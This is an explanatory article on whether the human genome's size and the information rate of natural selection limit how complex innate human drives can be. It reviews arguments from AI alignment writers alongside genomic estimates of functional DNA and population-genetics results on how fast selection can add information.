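# Genome size and the information rate of natural selection as bounds on innate human drives

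## What is the argument from genome size to human values?

The human genome is the complete set of DNA that a person inherits, and it carries the instructions for growing a body, including the brain. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is small by the standards of modern computing. Natural selection built up the useful part of the genome over a very long time, and much of that part handles functions such as energy supply and cell repair, which have little to do with what people want. Several writers on artificial intelligence and the brain argue from these facts that evolution had room to specify only a modest set of innate wants, so people must pick up most of what they care about during their lives.

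In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The human genome holds a small amount of information.
2. Natural selection adds useful information to it slowly, and mutation keeps eroding what selection has added.
3. Only part of the useful information concerns the brain, and only part of that concerns what the brain finds rewarding or aversive.
4. So the innate part of human values has a short description.
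5. So the rest of human values, which is most of them, comes from learning.

People who use the argument usually state only two or three of these steps and leave the others implicit. Steps 1 to 3 are biological claims that geneticists can in principle settle by measurement or modeling. Step 4 is a claim about information, and step 5 is a claim about minds that someone could reject even after accepting the first four.

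### The terms

DNA is a long double chain whose links are *base pairs*. Each base pair takes one of four forms, written A, C, G and T. The amount of information the chain can hold is measured in *bits*. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), defines a bit as the ability to eliminate half the possibilities. Picking one letter out of four takes two such halvings, so a base pair holds two bits. Bits can also measure the information supplied by *natural selection*, the process in which inherited variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. If half of a generation dies before breeding, that is one halving, and Yudkowsky reckons that selection has supplied at most one bit.

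A *drive*, such as hunger, is an innate tendency to find some state or stimulus rewarding or aversive. A *value*, such as a vegetarian's objection to meat, is anything an adult cares about, whatever mix of genes, experience and culture produced it. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) uses laughter to show how different the two can be. He suspects that the innate part of laughter is an odd arrangement of hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain. An adult's sense of humour somehow develops from this, but nobody could work out one from the other.

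A *prior* is everything a learner has before any experience. For a brain, this means the architecture, the starting wiring, the rules by which the wiring changes, and the reward signals. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives much the same list for artificial neural networks in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*. Drives fall under reward signals, so they are only part of what the genes have to provide for.

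*Description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object. The first million digits of pi have a short description because a few lines of code can print them. The shortest program for a million random digits is roughly the digits themselves. The measure ignores how long the program takes to run. It also depends on what the program may consult, since a program that can look things up in an encyclopedia is much shorter than one that has to include the encyclopedia.

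### Three limits, often run together

Step 1 of the argument rests on the *storage bound*, the most information that a genome of a given length can hold. This bound is two bits times the number of base pairs, so it doesn't depend on any theory of evolution.

Step 2 mixes two further limits. The *accumulation rate* is the number of bits per generation that selection adds to a population's genomes. The *maintenance bound* is the most information that selection can keep in those genomes despite new mutations. Copying errors arise in every generation, so selection has to remove harmful ones just to preserve the existing information, and the number of harmful errors grows with the number of bases that matter to the organism.

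A leaking bucket under a tap has the same three quantities: the size of the bucket, the flow from the tap, and the water level at which the leak drains water as fast as the tap adds it. In a large bucket, the water may stop rising at that level before the bucket is full.

Yudkowsky distinguished the two evolutionary limits in the comments under his 2007 essay, after a reader objected that a few bits of selection could give a function to a great many bases. He agreed, and gave the example of a gene that is duplicated by a copying error, after which the two copies mutate to do different jobs. This can produce many meaningful bases from few bits of selection. But every one of those bases is still exposed to copying errors in every generation, so the maintenance bound applies to all of them.

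The two limits also share an input, a selection pressure of about one bit per generation. Yudkowsky derived his maintenance bound by balancing that pressure against the mammalian error rate, so changing the figure changes the bound. Current theory no longer supports one bit per generation as a general ceiling, so any limit now comes mostly from the length of the genome and its *functional fraction*, the share of the genome whose sequence affects the organism's fitness.

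### Who has used the argument, and for what

The biological half of the argument is much older than the half about values. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* finds the idea of a cap on sustainable genetic information in the biologist George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and traces its essence to the population geneticists Motoo Kimura and perhaps Ronald Fisher. Robert Worden quantified the speed of evolution in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates his result that the genetic information expressed in some part of an organism typically grows by "a small fraction of a bit per generation", at a rate that depends on the selection pressure on that part. The limit interests people who study minds because it applies to each part separately, and so can be applied to the brain alone.

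In *What is Thought?* (2004), the physicist Eric Baum treated the shortness of the genetic program as a mark of quality, whereas later writers have more often treated it as a sign of how little the program can contain. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, reports that Baum put the effective program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, well below the storage bound, and guessed that evolution had run through some 10^35 creatures on the way to humans. Baum thought people generalise so well from little experience because this vast search produced such a small program, since a compact program that solves many problems has probably captured some real structure in the world. On his view, most of the learning behind a human mind took place before birth, over evolutionary time, and a child learning to talk is mostly attaching labels to concepts that its genes have already biased it to form.

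Those later writers mostly work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. One of them, John Wentworth, gave a talk on the subject in 2022, and a commenter on the recording paraphrased an argument and asked him about it. The argument was roughly that because the genome is small, the generators of human values, meaning whatever part of them the environment cannot teach, are no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector (which would be a crude circuit that responds to anything roughly face-shaped). Wentworth's reply defended the idea of simple generators but gave no count, so the figure of tens or hundreds is the commenter's. The argument is attractive for alignment because, if the generators are few and simple, researchers might find them and give an AI the same start.

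An online essay on the difficulty of alignment uses the genome differently. Its author points out that with unlimited computing power, one could simulate people from their DNA and some basic biochemistry, then study them until nothing about their values remained unknown. The genome therefore sets an approximate upper limit on the description length of human values, leaving aside history and social context. This limit applies to values as a whole, whereas the commenter's applies only to their generators, and it relies heavily on the rule that running time doesn't count toward description length.

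A 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, arguing that AI is easy to control, emphasized the relative simplicity of innate drives, according to a reply by Byrnes. Byrnes agrees that the drives are simple compared with a large trained AI model. He guesses that those behind compassion and the like would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. But he doesn't see why this should reassure anyone, since nobody knows what those lines are.

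*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* supposes that evolution made human motivation pass through a narrow channel, so that a small number of underlying quantities drive behaviour. An AI inferring people's values from their behaviour would then need about 200 times fewer examples, by the author's estimate. The author is confident that it would need fewer, but not about the figures. A commenter objected that a simple reward function does not limit the complexity of what a mind learns under it, because the mind also learns from a complex and specific world.

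*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* reaches a similar conclusion by considering where learned concepts form in the brain, without counting bits. A person's concept of death probably does not form at a predictable place, so genes cannot simply wire fear to it. The same is true of many other learned concepts.

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever revived the question in November 2025 when he raised a similar puzzle in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that a desire for food that smells good is easy to explain because smell is a chemical signal, and the genome can connect a sensor for it to the brain's reward system. People also care a great deal about their social standing, but no sensor detects it, and the brain has to infer it from many pieces of information. Sutskever is convinced that such desires are innate and thinks they evolved quite recently, but he knew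 of no good hypothesis for how evolution produced them.

The puzzle is a problem for the genome argument because, if Sutskever is right, a small genome encodes the kind of sophisticated desire that we would have expected people to learn.

Marblestone's interview with Patel was partly an attempt at an answer, based on Byrnes's theory that an innate part of the brain supplies rewards to a part that learns from scratch. Patel put the genome argument in programming terms, saying that a reward function can be a single line of code, so evolution could have produced a thousand of them without taking up much space. When he asked how many bases the innate circuits need, Marblestone had no figure. Marblestone said that much of the genome is needed just to make a working cell, something people share with yeast. He also expects the innate, reward-giving part of the brain to need a lot of genetic specification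 compared with the part that learns. On that view, the drives' share in step 3 could be fairly large, though the total being shared is small.

### The rival claim

Many people in the same circles hold that human values are too complex to write down briefly. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky states that an AI designed to do the right thing without looking any further at humans would need preferences containing a large amount of data, and that any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong.

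Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to want for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against shortening the list by claiming, for instance, that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness, he says, would have no use for freedom and would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. He also argues that because there are far fewer short programs than long strings of data, most long strings have no short program that generates them, so we should expect attempts to reduce value to a formula to fail.

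He contrasts this with finding out facts, which he thinks does have a simple core. Natural selection for locating fruit trees and noticing plots gave humans enough of that core to work out general relativity later. He thinks values have no such core, so good behaviour on familiar problems is a poor guide to behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Values may also be fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a worthwhile life could deliver none of the value if the missing 50 specified that someone must be conscious to live it.

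This may well be compatible with step 4, and the apparent contradiction comes partly from the word "short". Yudkowsky denies that Frankena's list would fit on one page of code. Patel's thousand lines would fill about twenty pages, and Baum's 80 million bits would fill several thousand, so a description could be tiny by the standards of a genome and still far too long for a slogan.

One claim is also about drives, while the other is about adult values. A simple generator could take in a great deal of experience and produce complicated values, which is roughly how Wentworth answered his questioner. Commenters on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* similarly note that learning within a lifetime produces new information, and that one genome can develop into many different people. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he denies only a "simple and non-meta solution", and instructions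 for finding out what people value would count as meta. He even allows that a very short program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appeared, but he sets that program aside because it would need an impossible amount of computing and would create and discard sentient beings.

Yudkowsky has made both claims. In a comment on his 2007 essay, he wrote that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into 25 megabytes. He derived this figure from the maintenance bound and withdrew it when a simulation did not support it. In the same comment, he wrote that the algorithmic complexity of a brain's neurons begins to increase once they are exposed to the environment.

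## How much information does the human genome hold?

The storage bound depends only on the length of the genome, which geneticists did not know exactly until 2022. Earlier reference sequences lacked about 8% of it, mostly repetitive stretches that older sequencing methods could not put in order. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled the gaps and counted 3,054,815,472 base pairs. At two bits each, the sequence takes up 6,109,630,944 bits, or about 764 megabytes, slightly more than a CD-ROM holds.

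The sequenced cells had no Y chromosome, which would add around 15 megabytes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a separate loop of DNA with 16,569 base pairs, or about 4 kilobytes.

### Two copies, repeats and compression

Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so the raw total is about 1.5 gigabytes. But the two copies are nearly the same. Copies from two different people typically differ at about one base in a thousand, or three million places. Recording each difference would take about 11.4 bits for its distance from the previous one and another 1.6 bits for which of the three other letters appears there, or about 5 megabytes in total. Longer insertions and deletions would add to this, but the second copy would still add very little information to the first.

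The argument about values concerns drives that nearly everyone has, so the roughly 750 megabytes of the genome that people have in common matter much more to it than the few megabytes that differ between individuals.

Repeats make up 53.9% of the sequence, and some of them compress very well. The genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins, sit in long rows of nearly identical units, each about 45,000 bases long. Nurk and colleagues' sequence contains 219 of these units, which take up 2.5 megabytes. A compressed file would need little more than one 11-kilobyte unit, an instruction to repeat it and a list of small corrections.

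Most repeats are less regular. They are the remains of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copied themselves to new places in the genome, often tens of millions of years ago. Mutation has altered each copy separately since then, and a compressed file has to record every change. Even if the repeats took up no space, the other 46% of the sequence would still take about 350 megabytes.

The genome's compressed size is also a poor measure of how much functional information it holds. DNA with no function accumulates mutations at random, and random sequences are hard to compress, so most of the compressed file may describe the parts of the genome that matter least to the organism.

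In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) avoid this problem by defining genetic information as the difference between the sequences evolution would tend to produce with selection and those it would tend to produce without it. Suppose selection fixes the letters at *n* sites and has no effect on the rest. If evolution ran again under the same conditions, those *n* letters would come out the same and the others probably would not, so the genome holds 2*n* bits. On this definition, the human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits and probably holds far fewer.

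### How much of the genome does anything?

Estimates of how much of the genome is functional range from about 1% to 80%, largely because researchers have measured different things. The lowest figure covers only the DNA that codes for protein. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) puts this at 1.22% of the genome, or about 9 megabytes. Genes also need DNA that controls when and where they are active, so this figure is too low for the whole functional fraction.

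The 80% figure comes from the same paper. ENCODE, a large collaboration that set out to map all the functional parts of the genome, examined 147 types of cell and recorded where the cells copied DNA into RNA, where proteins attached to the DNA and how the cells packaged it. It found that 80.4% of the genome, or about 614 megabytes, took part in at least one such event in at least one type of cell.

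This standard is very easy to meet, because a protein may stick to a stretch of DNA that resembles its usual target without any effect on the organism. *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts how critics soon complained that the consortium's definition of function was extremely loose. The project's later overview, *Perspectives on ENCODE*, is more cautious and treats the biochemical marks as signs of candidate elements that may help regulate genes.

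Another approach is to look for DNA that selection has preserved. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so DNA with an important function changes more slowly than the rest. Geneticists call the slowly changing parts *constrained*.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions to estimate how much DNA selection had protected. They aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distances between neighboring insertions or deletions. If selection had not acted on these mutations, the distances would have followed a predictable curve, with few very long ones. The real genomes had far more long ones than this, and the researchers based their estimate on the size of the excess.

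By this method, humans and mice share only about 69 million constrained bases, or 17 megabytes, while humans and horses share about 110 million. More closely related species share more because species gain and lose functional DNA over time, especially outside the protein-coding parts. Rands and colleagues fitted a curve to this trend and extended it to the present day. They concluded that selection now protects 253 million bases in humans, or about 63 megabytes, with a range of 55 to 72 megabytes.

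That last step is an extrapolation that assumes the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant, and the researchers warn that the result could be too high.

Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, had far more data. Their project, Zoonomia, aligned the genomes of 240 species, enough to score individual bases by how little they had changed. They compared scores across the whole genome with those of old transposable elements, which they assumed were free of selection, and estimated that at least 332 million bases (83 megabytes) are constrained. They could identify only 101 million of these individually (25 megabytes), and 80% of those lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

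Chris Ponting, who also worked on the 2014 estimate, notes in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023) that the new total is about a third higher, and that the Zoonomia methods did not allow for known differences in mutation rate along the genome. Zoonomia also checked 15.6 million sites where proteins bind to DNA and found that 88% were not conserved. Ponting infers that such binding only rarely regulates a gene, which helps to explain how ENCODE reached its figure of 80%.

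Comparisons across all mammals are worst at detecting DNA that became functional recently. That could include the DNA behind people's social desires, if those desires evolved as recently as Sutskever thinks. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory DNA that is constrained specifically in primates, and data from 141,456 people suggest that selection still acts on it.

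*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates current selection from variation among living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so the numbers of rare and common variants in a region show roughly how harmful its mutations are. The paper infers that about 9% of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a bias in its method.

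These three methods make different assumptions but all give estimates between about 8% and 12%, and their agreement supports that range better than any one of the studies would alone. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* estimates 33.3%, or about 250 megabytes, but it counts biochemical activity as evidence of function alongside conservation, so it partly shares ENCODE's problem. The harm from new mutations is a separate reason to doubt the highest estimates.

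### Why a constrained base holds less than two bits

The 63-megabyte figure assumes that every constrained base holds two full bits. This would be true only if a single letter worked at each site and selection always kept it there.

In many places, more than one letter works. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time, and any triplet that starts with GG codes for the amino acid glycine. Specifying glycine therefore takes four bits, although the triplet could store six. In the Zoonomia data, 74.1% of bases are measurably constrained where any change of letter would change the amino acid, compared with 18.5% where all four letters give the same one.

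Selection can also favour a letter without guaranteeing it. If the favoured letter would appear in 70% of reruns of evolution and each of the other three in 10%, the site holds only 0.64 bits.

Some DNA may matter only for its length. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of nematode worms, raises the possibility that the spacer DNA between a gene and its control switch can tolerate changes to its letters but not to its length. A spacer of a thousand bases could store two thousand bits, but specifying one of a thousand possible lengths takes only about ten bits. Rands and colleagues would have counted the whole spacer as constrained, because they looked only at insertions and deletions.

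Nobody has measured the average number of bits per constrained base in the human genome. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 seems a reasonable guess, which gives a total of 16 to 62 megabytes for 253 to 332 million constrained bases. Baum's estimate of 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, is a little below this range. Yudkowsky's estimate of 25 megabytes, which he later withdrew, is within it, though he used a different method.

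The rest of the genome could raise the total, because very weak selection at many sites can add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 sites, each with two possible variants. Selection was so weak that each site held only 0.088 bits, but together the sites held about 88 bits, and the trait ended up far from where it would have been without selection.

If each of the roughly 2.7 billion unconstrained bases in the human genome had a favoured letter that appeared 30% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance, together they would add about 3 megabytes. At 40%, they would add about 26 megabytes. The true addition is probably smaller, because selection seems unlikely to favour a particular letter at nearly every site. But Di and colleagues found that weak selection is widespread. The most conserved 5% of noncoding sites accounted for less than a fifth of the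 harmful noncoding mutations, and many of the other harmful mutations were at sites that comparisons between species would miss.

### How much of it is for the brain, and for drives?

The Human Protein Atlas, a catalogue of where in the body each gene is active, lists roughly four-fifths of protein-coding genes as active in the brain. Only a little over a tenth are markedly more active there than in other tissues. Either number could be called the brain's share of genes, and they differ by a factor of six or more.

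Organs share genes, which makes it hard to divide the genome among them. The hormone oxytocin drives contractions during labour and also affects social bonding, so its gene serves both the womb and the brain. Neurons also need the genes that keep any cell alive. Counting every gene an organ uses as part of its share would make the shares add up to several times the genome, while counting only the genes that nothing else uses would leave most of the genome unassigned.

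Counting genes also leaves out the DNA that controls them, which makes up most of the constrained sequence. Some evidence suggests that a large share of this control DNA serves the brain. *The Evolution of Ultraconserved Elements in Vertebrates* examines stretches of DNA that have barely changed across very distantly related species. These stretches overlap with likely control switches more often than expected by chance, especially switches identified in the embryonic brain and spinal cord. But they make up only a tiny part of the genome, so they don't show what percentage of control DNA serves the brain genome-wide.

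There is no measurement, not even a disputed one, of how much of the brain's share goes to drives, and Marblestone had no figure for it. The table below uses a range of 1% to 50%, which is meant to include most people's guesses.

| Quantity | Megabytes | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence, at two bits per base | 764 | Direct count |
| Constrained bases, at two bits each | 63–83 | Inference from comparing genomes |
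| Constrained bases, at 0.5–1.5 bits each | 16–62 | Guess, informed by the genetic code |
| Brain's share, at 10–80% | 1.6–50 | Choice of how to count shared genes |
| Drives' share, at 1–50% of the brain's | 0.016–25 | Guess |

The last row ranges from about eight pages of plain text to several times the complete works of Shakespeare. Most of that spread comes from the two steps that nobody knows how to measure, so sequencing more genomes will not narrow it much.

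Sixteen kilobytes, the bottom of the range, would give each of a hundred drives 160 bytes, which is enough for a simple rule if the brain already has the parts that the rule refers to. At the top of the range, each would get 250 kilobytes. The genome is much too small to list all the brain's connections, but its size alone does not rule out a long list of drives.

### What else does a fertilised egg inherit?

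A fertilised egg starts with more than a DNA sequence. It has membranes, mitochondria, thousands of kinds of protein and RNA, and the ribosomes it needs to make more protein. It also inherits chemical marks on its DNA, some of which affect whether a gene is active.

The genome can be as small as it is partly because it doesn't have to specify how to build a cell from nothing. The egg supplies the cell, much as an encyclopedia supplies facts that a short program can look up. A complete description of a newborn would therefore have to include the egg, and would be longer than the genome. For the argument about values, it matters whether the egg supplies anything specific about what people will want.

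The rest of the egg probably adds very little information to the DNA. Most of the egg's molecules are products of the mother's genes, so the DNA already contains the instructions for making them. Much of the remaining machinery does the same basic jobs in yeast, which has no brain, so it probably holds little information specific to building one.

The chemical marks are a better candidate, because they can differ between eggs that have the same sequence. The best studied mark, methylation, occurs mainly where a C comes just before a G, and the human genome has about 28 million such places. If each one held an independent bit, they would add 3.5 megabytes. But the embryo erases most of these marks soon after fertilisation, and again in the cells that will become its own eggs or sperm. Selection can build a complicated design only in something that parents copy faithfully for many generations,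 and few of the marks last that long.

Cloning gives a rough test of how much depends on the egg. In 2020, researchers took the nucleus of a preserved black-footed ferret cell, which contains nearly all the cell's DNA, and put it into an egg from a domestic ferret. A domestic ferret carried the pregnancy and gave birth to a black-footed ferret. The two species are close relatives, so their eggs may supply much the same things. Attempts to combine more distant species usually fail early in development. An egg therefore has to be compatible with the DNA it receives, but the features that separate these two species seem to come mostly from the nucleus.

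## How fast can natural selection add information to a genome?

A genome that can store hundreds of megabytes could still hold very little useful information if selection adds it slowly. At the old estimate of one bit per generation, anything that evolved as recently as our own species could contain hardly any new useful information. That estimate is not a general limit, but a similar one may apply to certain kinds of change.

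### Where the one-bit limit came from

In the old argument, selection supplies one bit each time deaths halve a generation, so it supplies b bits if only one offspring in 2^b survives to breed. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of a couple with 16 children, two of whom survive, which is three bits. It settles on roughly one bit per generation for mammals.

Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, models this formally with a population that starts with N genotypes in equal numbers and undergoes selection until only the fittest remains. Identifying a random individual's genotype takes log2 N bits at the start and none at the end, so selection has gained log2 N bits by eliminating N − 1 genotypes. Gaining ten bits requires eliminating 1,023 of 1,024 genotypes. Krakauer adds that learning can avoid this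 loss, because a brain can drop a false hypothesis without anyone dying.

The same number appears in J. B. S. Haldane's *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), which turned a general feeling that evolution is slow into a calculation. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, began with the peppered moth. Until about 1800, most of these moths in England were pale and hard to see against lichen. Then smoke killed the lichen and blackened the trees, birds ate the pale moths, and a gene for dark wings spread. If ten other independently inherited features had come under equally strong selection at once, each halving the population, only one moth in 1,024 would have survived. The species would presumably have died out, though it could easily have survived the ten episodes if they had come in ten different centuries.

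Haldane then worked out how many deaths it takes for a new form of a gene to replace an old one. The number is the same over a wide range of selection strengths, because stronger selection kills more carriers of the old form in each generation but takes proportionally fewer generations. In the simplest case, where each organism has one copy of the gene, the total is ln(1/p) times the population, where p is the share that had the new form at the start. If one organism in 10,000 starts with the new form, the deaths add up to about nine times the population.

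Replacing one form of a gene with another usually takes more deaths in animals with two copies of each gene, because a single copy of the new form may not show its full effect. Haldane put the typical total at 30 times the population size. If such deaths take a tenth of each generation, one replacement needs 300 generations. According to a review essay in *Inference*, he thought the number of deaths required was perhaps the main factor setting the speed of evolution.

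Motoo Kimura (1961) converted these deaths into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He defined the information in a genetic change by how improbable the change would have been by chance. A form carried by one organism in 10,000 has one chance in 10,000 of taking over without selection, so its success counts as log2 10,000, or about 13 bits. (This exceeds the two bits a base pair can store because Kimura's measure starts from the newcomer's small chance of taking over, while the two-bit figure assumes that all four letters are equally likely.) The result is Haldane's nine populations' worth of deaths in different units, since dividing the natural logarithm of 10,000 by ln 2 gives log2 10,000.

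The rate of gain is therefore proportional to the cost of selection. Kimura put this cost at 0.199 per generation, which gives a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That is a little below the low end of the 16 to 62 megabytes that comparisons between genomes suggest for the constrained part of the human genome, so the slow rate does not look absurd.

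Robert Worden instead measured the genetic information that shows up in an organism's observable features. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later everyone has blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also counts as one bit. Worden argued in 1995 that a species with N offspring per couple can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, and that this limit applies to all parts of the body combined. He said his proof was not rigorous, but he expected any error to be small compared with the other factors that slow evolution.

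In a 2022 postscript to that paper, Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. No animal is likely to get all 40 bits right by luck, so the organ has to evolve in stages. He supposes ten stages of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. About one animal in 16 has the first four bits right by chance. With a 2% advantage, this type takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, and then the second stage can start. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

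Worden also applies the limit to brains. Animals with complex brains have existed for roughly 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit to the brain's design in each generation, the design of any animal's brain would contain at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the brain's share in the previous section. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about two million years, so Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and that language must mostly reuse older abilities.

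### What sex changes

Each of Haldane's moths dies if it lacks any one of ten good features. Suppose instead that the birds eat the half of the moths with the fewest good features. If each feature starts in half the population, the average moth has five of the ten and the average survivor has 6.2. Each good feature therefore goes from 50% of the population to about 62% in one generation. Half the moths die, as they would if the birds selected for a single feature, but all ten features become more common.

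For this to continue, some of the next generation must be better than their parents. Sex makes that possible by combining good features from two parents in one offspring.

The physicist David MacKay built a model of this process in a 1999 paper and included it in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Each genome in the model is a string of G bits, and each bit is either good or bad. An individual's fitness is its number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles by reproduction, and then the less fit half dies.

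If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one good bit per generation, much as Kimura and Worden would have predicted. Offspring are near copies of one parent, so the whole population soon descends from a few of the best genomes. Most of the variation that selection acts on is then gone, and new mutations replace it slowly. A good bit that arises in a mediocre genome is usually lost when that genome dies out.

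With recombination, where each child gets a mixture of two parents' genomes, the gain is of the order of √G. Worden uses a G of 100 million for the human genome when he discusses the model. If the bits start out random, the average individual has 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of half of √G, or 5,000. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so killing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000 good bits.

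Mixing the survivors' genomes then restores most of the spread, and the next generation can gain thousands more bits. The gain shrinks as the population nears its optimum, because nearly everyone then has the good version of nearly every bit and few differences remain. But a large population gets there in a few tens of thousands of generations, whereas gaining one bit per generation would take about 50 million.

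Worden rejects this model as "not relevant to any living species", mainly because it treats fitness as a sum. A protein works only if it folds properly, and folding depends on its whole sequence in a complicated way. Many processes in a cell are chains of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and the whole chain fails if one enzyme does. He says that fitness must at the very least be a product of many terms.

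However, MacKay's conclusion largely holds even if the effects of variants on fitness multiply. In the simulation by Hledík and colleagues described in the previous section, each good variant multiplied an individual's fitness by 1.01, and selection still shaped all 1,000 sites together. MacKay also tried a version in which pairs of bits interacted, and the genome still gained information quickly.

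Worden also argues that sex cannot make a new type spread any faster once it exists. This is true of a single type, but his ten stages take 1,300 generations because they must happen one after another. Improvements that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time. In MacKay's model, each bit spreads slowly. The good version of a bit goes from 50% to about 50.004% of the population in the first generation, and the total gain is large only because this happens at 100 million sites.

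The objection is much stronger when the value of one letter depends on many others (*epistasis*). In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) compare two extreme cases for a genome of 5 million letters that starts out random. In both, evolution keeps any single mutation that helps and stops when no single mutation would help. If the letters act independently, about three-quarters of them change, and the population ends up with the best possible genome, which holds 10 million bits.

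If every letter affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations because the population has reached a genome that no single change can improve, although far better genomes exist. Only about one letter in 300,000 has changed by then, so nearly the whole sequence is still random.

Even so, a further change to any letter would do harm, so selection now protects all 5 million. Counting protected letters would give 10 million bits, although selection supplied almost none of them. This is another reason to treat the previous section's 63 to 83 megabytes of constrained DNA as a maximum.

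Real genomes are somewhere between these extremes. Worden is probably right about features whose parts are useless until they fit together, and MacKay's model is a fair approximation for traits like height, where thousands of genetic differences each have a small and more or less independent effect. So one bit per generation may describe some traits well, but neither Worden nor Kimura showed that it holds for all of them.

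### A limit that covers both cases

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* says that Worden's result must either be wrong or need an additional assumption. Hledík and colleagues identified that assumption by proving a more general limit, which applies to both sexual and asexual populations and allows for interactions between genes.

Their measure of information, which compares outcomes with and without selection, is called *relative entropy*. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information is

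D = Σ ψ(u) log2 [ψ(u)/φ(u)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. This is the formula behind the previous section's 0.64 bits for a site where the favoured letter appears 70% of the time.

This measure, relative entropy, answers another of Worden's complaints, that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. A good bit in the model differs from a bit of information. MacKay's first cull produces 4,000 extra good bits, but it barely changes the odds at each site, so the total gain in relative entropy is only about half a bit. But the shifts accumulate, and doubling a small shift quadruples the information. After a thousand generations the total is in the hundreds of thousands of bits, so the average rate is well above one bit per generation on this stricter measure too.

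The *cost of selection*, C, is the amount of variation in relative fitness that selection uses up in a generation. If x is the share of the population with some genotype and w is that genotype's fitness divided by the average, then

C = Σ x w log2 w,

summed over all genotypes. If the better half of a population has all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and C is exactly one bit. If half the population has 20% more offspring than average and the other half has 20% fewer, C is about 0.03 bits.

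Kimura's and Worden's rules both amount to saying that a population cannot gain more than C bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove that the limit is instead

gain per generation ≤ kNC,

where N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when each offspring has two parents that selection has acted on. The new limit is N or 2N times the old one.

The extra factor appears because a new generation is the result of many separate draws. Producing N offspring with two parents each takes 2N picks of a parent, and selection can bias every pick. C measures the bias in one pick, and the old rule in effect counted only one. Similarly, one toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives almost no evidence about whether the coin is fair, but 10,000 tosses give a lot, because each one adds a little information.

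Kimura himself found a similar dependence on population size. In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995), he pointed out that Haldane's figure of one replacement per 300 generations assumed an infinite population. In a finite one, some variants spread through the whole population by luck, and selection only has to improve their chances.

### Why weak selection is cheaper

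Hledík and colleagues show how much this matters with a single useful variant that starts in one member of a population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Selection can guarantee that it spreads only if no other member reproduces. The information gained is log2 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost, as the old rule predicts.

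Now suppose that weak selection raises the chance of success only from 1% to 2%. Their formula gives a gain of about 0.0056 bits. The cost is roughly 0.00006, so the gain is nearly 100 bits per unit of cost. About 1,200 independent variants under this kind of selection would together yield the same 6.6 bits for a total cost of about 0.07.

Strong selection is wasteful because some of it only makes a variant spread faster. Information depends only on whether the variant eventually spreads to everyone or disappears. A variant is extremely unlikely to spread through the whole population in one generation by chance, so making that happen takes a lot of selection, but the result is the same as if the variant had drifted upward over many generations. The earlier calculations left out chance, so selection had to account for all of a variant's spread, and the amount required was always high.

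Selecting too hard can also reduce long-term improvement. Breeders who do this get a quick response at first, but they lose the genetic diversity that later improvement depends on.

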